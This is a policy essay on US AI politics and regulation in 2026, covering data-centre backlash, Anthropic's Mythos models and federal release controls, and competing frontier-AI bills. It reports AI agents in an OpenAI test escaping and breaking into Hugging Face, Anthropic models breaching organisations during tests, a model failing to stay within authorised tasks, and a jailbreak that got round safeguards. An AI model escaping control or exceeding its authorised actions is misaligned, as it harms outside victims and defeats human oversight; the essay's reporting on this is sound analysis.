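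Voters had become hostile to the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that some 23% called data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But voters cared more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, so Republicans might well have lost badly even without any quarrel over AI.

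Voters can also oppose data centres without supporting what Public First wants. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres and similar projects. A moratorium on construction may slow AI a little, but it does not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. A new member of Congress could satisfy most of these voters without doing anything about the safety of frontier models.

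### Blocking a law and passing one

NDTV Profit argues that AI money can stop or weaken a law more easily than it can pass one, because a federal law must get through both chambers and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made a similar point after the election when he said AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Bloomberg met that obstacle in 2013, when he had 54 senators on his side. SB 1047 also fits the argument, because its opponents needed to win over only the governor, while its supporters needed both chambers as well.

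However, whoever wants to keep the existing law has the advantage, and that isn't always the industry. When investors and AI companies wanted Congress to override state laws, they needed a majority, and they failed twice. California and New York also passed their laws over industry opposition, though in weakened form. These episodes support the claim about blocking, but not the stronger claim that the industry's money always beats the safety donors' money.

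People can also easily credit money with blocking legislation that would have failed anyway. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and it had passed none on frontier models before Leading the Future existed. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which studies campaign finance, told Scripps News during the campaign that the AI spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expected members to fear angry voters more than AI money. The election results support Jacquez's view for now, though voters may lose interest long before donors do.

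Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump's administration for months to allow chip sales to China. In December 2025 it agreed, without a vote in Congress, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Like Theodore Roosevelt's assurance to US Steel, this permission needed only the executive's approval, but it could still be attacked afterwards. In November the New York Times found that some approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, and members of both parties pushed to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding some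 restrictions. Nvidia said it had already halted its H200 shipments to China.

Each network can still block the other's bills in the new Senate. With 56 seats, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes for a safety law, and Trump could still veto it. Leading the Future's donors also need 60 votes for a national law that overrides the states, and many of those would have to come from Democrats who had just campaigned against their industry. If neither side can pass a law, the laws in California and New York will stand, which suits the safety donors better than Leading the Future's donors.

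## Claude Mythos Preview and federal control of model releases in 2026

The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI executive order on its first day and promised to leave the industry alone. But in April 2026, without waiting for Congress, it began to control which models companies could release and to whom. The change followed a capability demonstration in which nobody was hurt. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

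### A model that finds flaws in software

Software contains flaws that attackers can use to steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. Until recently, only a few skilled people could find the serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

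Outsiders could not check most of these claims, because Anthropic kept the details of unrepaired flaws secret. But the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises in breaking into a test system. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

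Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. The model also failed a simulation of an industrial control system, though a newer version passed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic limited access because attackers could have used the model to exploit the flaws before anyone repaired them. It gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic may also have had other reasons. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* adds that the company was short of computing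 power, and calling a product too dangerous to sell also generates publicity for it.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reports that they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against expecting immediate disaster, but a weaker one against Mythos Preview's cyber ability, which the British tests had confirmed, at least on easy targets.

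### Banks, agencies and an informal hold

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. They wanted the banks to know about Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Officials need no special legal power to hold such a meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

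The officials initiated the meeting with the bankers, many of whom were already in Washington for another one. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the bank meeting was "undoubtedly" a reflection of those talks. The timing fits, but the connection is probable rather than certain.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, on 17 April. The Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so Amodei could offer the government access to the model as well as warn about it. The White House called the meeting productive. When reporters asked Trump about it, he answered "I have no idea",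 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

It is unclear how far the government, rather than Anthropic, was keeping the model from the public. Anthropic presented the limits as its own decision. Hassett said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release "until our officials have figured everything out", which sounds more like a condition. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that the White House then blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing but cites no legal basis for it, and Anthropic may have just gone along with a request.

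Other developers made voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to such reviews in May, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

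### The order that Trump postponed

Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do next. In May Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the tests.

Officials eventually agreed on a draft executive order that would let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The White House invited the main AI companies' leaders to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare.

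David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI adviser in March but still attended briefings, had called President Trump. Sacks had reportedly indicated that week that he would not oppose the order, but he now told Trump that voluntary testing would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

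So private access to a president changed a federal decision after a warning event, but the rich men with that access used it to oppose safety testing. Musk's part is the most surprising, because he had supported California's SB 1047, which was much stricter than this order. Kahn does not report exactly what Musk said to Trump. Since xAI had just agreed to CAISI's reviews, he may have objected to the 90 days or to the security agencies' role more than to testing itself. The day after the calls, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had once funded, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

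The callers won a twelve-day delay and a shorter review. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as "nearly identical" to it. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days with a model, down from 90, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role in the consultations. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. According to Quartz, Sacks praised the result because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

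The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rests on the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. It works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
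3. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models. BGR does not list this clause among the notable changes, so it was presumably already in the May draft, and Sacks was probably not responsible for it.

The law firm King & Spalding reports that the White House denied overseeing models at all, on the grounds that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The denial is hard to reconcile with the order. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, points out that the arrangement was voluntary in form but set up classified tests and a review period that the government would manage.

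### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was a commercial product with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was switching off both models for everyone.

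Lutnick used export-control law, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. He could not have relied on the executive order, because it was voluntary and its testing framework did not exist yet. Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter stating that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

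Whether Lutnick had the power to do this depends largely on what counts as an export. Fable 5's users send it questions and get answers, but never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of technology stretches the term considerably. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Under those rules, sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States also doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from the program to the original code.

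The government could reply that foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. But the other difficulties would remain. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court with little reason to settle the question.

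The motive is also unclear. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. It believed the real cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen this jailbreak used to find only a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and the government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

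The jailbreak came from Amazon, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this in testimony to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment and referred the committee to CAISI for it.

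Both accounts can be true, since a call from Jassy could have prompted the assessment. In that case, the strictest federal control on any AI model began with a private call from the head of a large firm. Amazon was one of Anthropic's partners and sold access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose business from a suspension. Jassy may have wanted only a repair.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Kahn had noticed in May that officials paid less attention to GPT-5.5, although it was almost as capable as Mythos Preview. On 26 June, however, OpenAI limited the launch of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no published order required it to, so Anthropic was no longer the only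 company affected.

On the same day, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress". Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and that Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to the Free Press Journal. It also promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it released future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

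### The executives' complaint and the government's answer

Much of the technology industry had donated to Trump's campaign because he promised to deregulate AI. By late June, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that his case-by-case control did more damage than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). Some in the industry missed Biden's kind of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In July, Fortune quoted Microsoft president Brad Smith calling the policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

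The comparison with Biden's order seems fair on one point. Biden's order only required reports, while Lutnick's letter took a product away from its users in an evening, and other companies could not tell what would prompt a similar letter. But the letter affected one company for 18 days, while Biden's rule applied to every developer of very large models. Some of the executives had also helped create the situation they disliked. One person told Axios that the suspension might not have happened if government and industry had agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. A company that had supported Biden's rules could complain about the lack of such an agreement more easily than one that had paid to get rid of those rules.

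Congress could have replaced the letters with a statute. A bipartisan AI safety bill had appeared in the House, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes Congress as frozen on AI as the midterms approached.

Kessler defended the administration at the July hearing. He said that an is-informed letter does not need the multi-department review that a licence application gets, and that the June order was the current framework, though he expected more rules. He did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Members of both parties were unconvinced. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and a Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

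Kessler also said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. Sacks had warned Trump in May that a future administration might make the testing compulsory, and within two months Trump's own administration was threatening something close to that.

The executives did get a more regular process. By 4 August officials had finished the voluntary testing framework and were discussing it with AI companies, according to Gioino (2026). Senate Democrats still called the administration's approach "ad hoc" and claimed it was driving American firms to cheaper Chinese models.

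### Who changed the government's mind

Founders had warned about AI for more than ten years, but the Trump administration spent its first year removing rules. It began to act on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and had a signed order eight weeks later, so the model's demonstration was probably the main cause of the change. The Information also reported that models such as Mythos upended Trump's AI agenda by frightening bank executives, intelligence agencies and others.

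Trump's order addresses hacking, a danger that officials already understood and that had also worried Obama. It does not call for tests of whether a model might escape human control, the danger that had troubled Musk and Tallinn.

Bessent led much of the early response, and the NSA got the classified tests, so the Treasury and the security agencies shaped the policy more than the founders did. The banks gave officials a reason to hurry, but none of the reports describes them asking for limits on releases. The founders' earlier campaign may have helped indirectly. CAISI continued the testing that began under Biden after the 2023 warnings, and Kessler relied on it to justify the suspension.

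Amodei's influence in April came from running Anthropic, which had built a model that broke into computers. He could show the model to Bessent and decide who used it, at a time when federal agencies wanted it. A donor such as Dustin Moskovitz could pay for experts in Washington but had no such model to show officials. Amodei's control of the model got Anthropic a meeting at the White House, even though the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

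Anthropic did not control what the government did next. It had supported the testing plan before Trump shortened the review. It also believed that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. The government began blocking releases without such a statute, starting with Anthropic's own product.

If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would probably have learned about such abilities within a few months, because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good and the British institute was testing both companies' models. Anthropic's decision gave defenders a head start and made the announcement more alarming, since the company had turned down sales to make its point. But a company can also hide a dangerous ability, because the June order still lets developers choose whether to show the government a model before release.

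## The Hugging Face attack and the calls to slow AI, July–December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part five days later. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, Agence France-Presse reported in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

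The attack met most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, and the public and Congress learned about it at nearly the same time. People also agreed on who had caused it, which they never did with COVID-19. It came closer than Mythos Preview to the danger that Musk and Tallinn had described for years, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, although a sceptic could answer that OpenAI had told them to attack something.

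### The founders agree and the president refuses

The alarm grew in early September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) recounts. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he meant slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. He restates his plan in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026):

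1. AI companies let in outside evaluators and give them roughly the access an employee has.
2. Democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety but keeps its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said they agreed with Amodei, even though Musk and Altman had been on opposite sides of a lawsuit that spring. Zuckerberg was the main exception. On 15 September he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

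The argument about rich backers holds only if they want roughly the same thing, and in September 2026 they came closer to this than ever before. They mostly agreed on a direction, but nobody had settled how much AI should slow down or who would decide. The one specific promise, which OpenAI matched, was to give evaluators access.

Trump responded on 14 September. He called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He also dismissed the effort to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The founders may have expected the rules to hurt their rivals more, or they may have been frightened. A warning event is supposed to overcome officials' disbelief, but two months after the attack Trump, the most important official, still did not believe the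 warnings.

The Chinese government didn't welcome the essay either. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But later that month, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the hotline, which resembles a small part of his third step, but Trump is unlikely to have arranged it for Amodei's sake.

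### Congress before the election

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House had only one more week in session before the midterms. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance of a law before the election was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to ask the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a short bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. He thought anything larger would be impossible before the election and probably after it.

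Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, explained Congress's delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Hundreds of AI agents had attacked an American company two months earlier, so either that attack wasn't alarming enough or Congress needs more than an alarming event to act.

Ordinary procedure helped stall AI legislation in Congress. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and eleven bills got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that Ted Cruz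 postponed his Senate committee's vote on AI bills on 29 July because senators could not agree on a package. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack eight days earlier.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the attack, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

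Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured tests. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which prompted it, because OpenAI had not released the model involved and the attack began inside a test.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

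Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also signed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes mostly voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though the accord leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

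The accord is the lowest grade of policy action, like the promises Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023. Amodei says it called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If so, he got government support for his first proposal in only seventeen days. That proposal also required the least from the government, and a president who rejects binding rules can easily sign a voluntary accord. The attack alone had not led Trump to sign anything in August, and he would have had less reason to do so before the midterms without Amodei's essay and the public agreement of Amodei's rivals.

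In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the deadline rests only on the accord, a company that misses it presumably breaks no law. But the administration used export-control law to suspend Anthropic's models in June, so a company might still be reluctant to refuse.

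The choice of auditor may matter more than the deadline, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. California legislators had been working on this problem since 2025. SB 813, as introduced that year by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed having the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and giving certified developers a partial defence against lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblywoman Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and follow set standards. Both bills predate the Hugging Face attack, so the idea of outside auditing did not originate with the founders who signed the accord.

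### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published the sequel on 30 November, four weeks after Democrats had won both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Republicans, following Trump, had done little to regulate AI and that this could change when Democrats take over in January. Amodei thinks a federal law should have at least five elements:

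1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. It would have to tell the public about serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, through a defined legal process.
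3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators the access of an employee. They could work for the government or for a licensed private body, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The regulator could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
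5. **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds of capability and say what safeguards a model above each one needs. It could block a model without those safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent risk.

The speed limit, the newest of the five ideas, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If a model takes *d* days to build with the previous model's help, and the company must then wait *w* days before using it to help build the next one, there will be about 365/(*d* + *w*) generations a year.

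If *d* is 30, the company builds 12 generations a year without a wait, four with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. Even if AI reduced *d* almost to zero, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year. The 30-day build time is invented, and a regulator would also need to consider how large a step each generation is. But the formula shows why a fixed wait has little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast development. Amodei compares a fixed wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor.

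The fifth principle is close to licensing, at least for the most capable models, although Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023. Amodei prefers this kind of blocking to a cap on computing power.

Anthropic's position on state laws also seems to have changed. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed "surgical" preemption, limited to the safety matters that the federal law covered. By November, Amodei wanted a federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

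He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay at about the same time, calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", a goal that nobody is likely to oppose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says Amodei's proposals are more detailed and set more explicit limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

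### What the companies did without a law

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company will test a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. In the example above, this wait would allow about eight generations a year, so it is much weaker than what Amodei wants the law to require.

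OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August, Axios reported. In late September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

The companies therefore acted months before Congress could have. But each chose the length of its delay, and outsiders cannot easily tell a delay for safety from a project that is running late. A critic quoted by Hot Air accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling it "heroic moral restraint". Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept releasing frontier models and said they plan to slow the work without stopping it, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports. Anthropic released two models in November.

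Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company little, or that rules like these would benefit it. But the shares had been volatile since they began trading, so the rise may have been unrelated to the announcement.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Under each, a Commerce Department regulator would oversee the testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The comparison below mostly follows Hashim and colleagues. For FRONTIER, it uses WLRN's account of the July version to describe the blocking power, and Lau and colleagues to describe the rules on self-improvement.

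| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, if it seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs before release | The commerce secretary, in case of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
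| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Self-improvement | CAISI, the government's testing centre, may limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight | No direct limit | Companies disclose it and undergo audits |
| Status on 4 December | Discussion draft in the House | New Senate bill without a Republican sponsor | Revised without its Republican co-author |

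Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three because under it CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. This seems to go further than Amodei's rule, which would make companies pay only when they have failed to take reasonable care. If agents escaped from a well-run test and attacked somebody, his rule might leave the victim to bear the loss.

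The main weakness of SAFE is that most of its rules would begin 18 months after the law passed, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Trump signed it in June 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until December 2028. By comparison, the AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to write its rules within 90 days. MONITOR would turn the administration's improvised control of releases into a formal licensing system. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

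FRONTIER is the oldest. Its core was part of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had published as a draft on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the draft's main terms. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, by certain means such as a cyberattack.

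In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far, but judged that the loss of state laws made it "net-negative as written".

Trahan and Obernolte introduced FRONTIER as a separate bill on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version would still have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, incident reports and similar matters. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. She is still talking to Obernolte, who has not signed on to the revised version.

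Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, still wants his kill-switch bill passed before then. Some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI bills and advise Congress after incidents.

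The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, suggested to AP that Democrats try to fit their proposals to a framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, electricity customers and intellectual property, among other things. A law that follows the framework might pass, but it could leave out nearly everything Amodei proposed.

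### Objections and replies

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The critics disagree about whether he asks for too much or too little.

Hot Air's main complaint is that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies understands these models well enough to audit them, and that many of those who do belong to organisations with ties to Anthropic's founders or funders. Amodei's plan would allow evaluators to come directly from the government, and SAFE would require it. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's friends would supervise its competitors, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified people, so the government might hire some of the same ones.

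In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would force a reluctant company to do much. He thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He also says that evaluators have not yet received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

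If a regulator could block a model's release, companies would have a reason to satisfy it, which would address some of this criticism. But a regulator that relies on bad reports will not know when to block a release.

The industry also worries about trade secrets. When the June draft appeared, the trade group NetChoice said the draft's audits and data-sharing could expose companies' secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups replied that having no outside auditors would be riskier. The problem looks manageable because bank supervisors already see much confidential information, though a leak from an AI company could do more harm than one from a bank.

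Hot Air also includes an allegation that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated sample legislation covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. If the allegation is true, the rule would cover models trained with one-hundredth of the computing power used for the most advanced ones. Amodei writes that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Congress could ensure this by adding a revenue test like the one in the June draft, which would exempt a start-up however much computing power it used.

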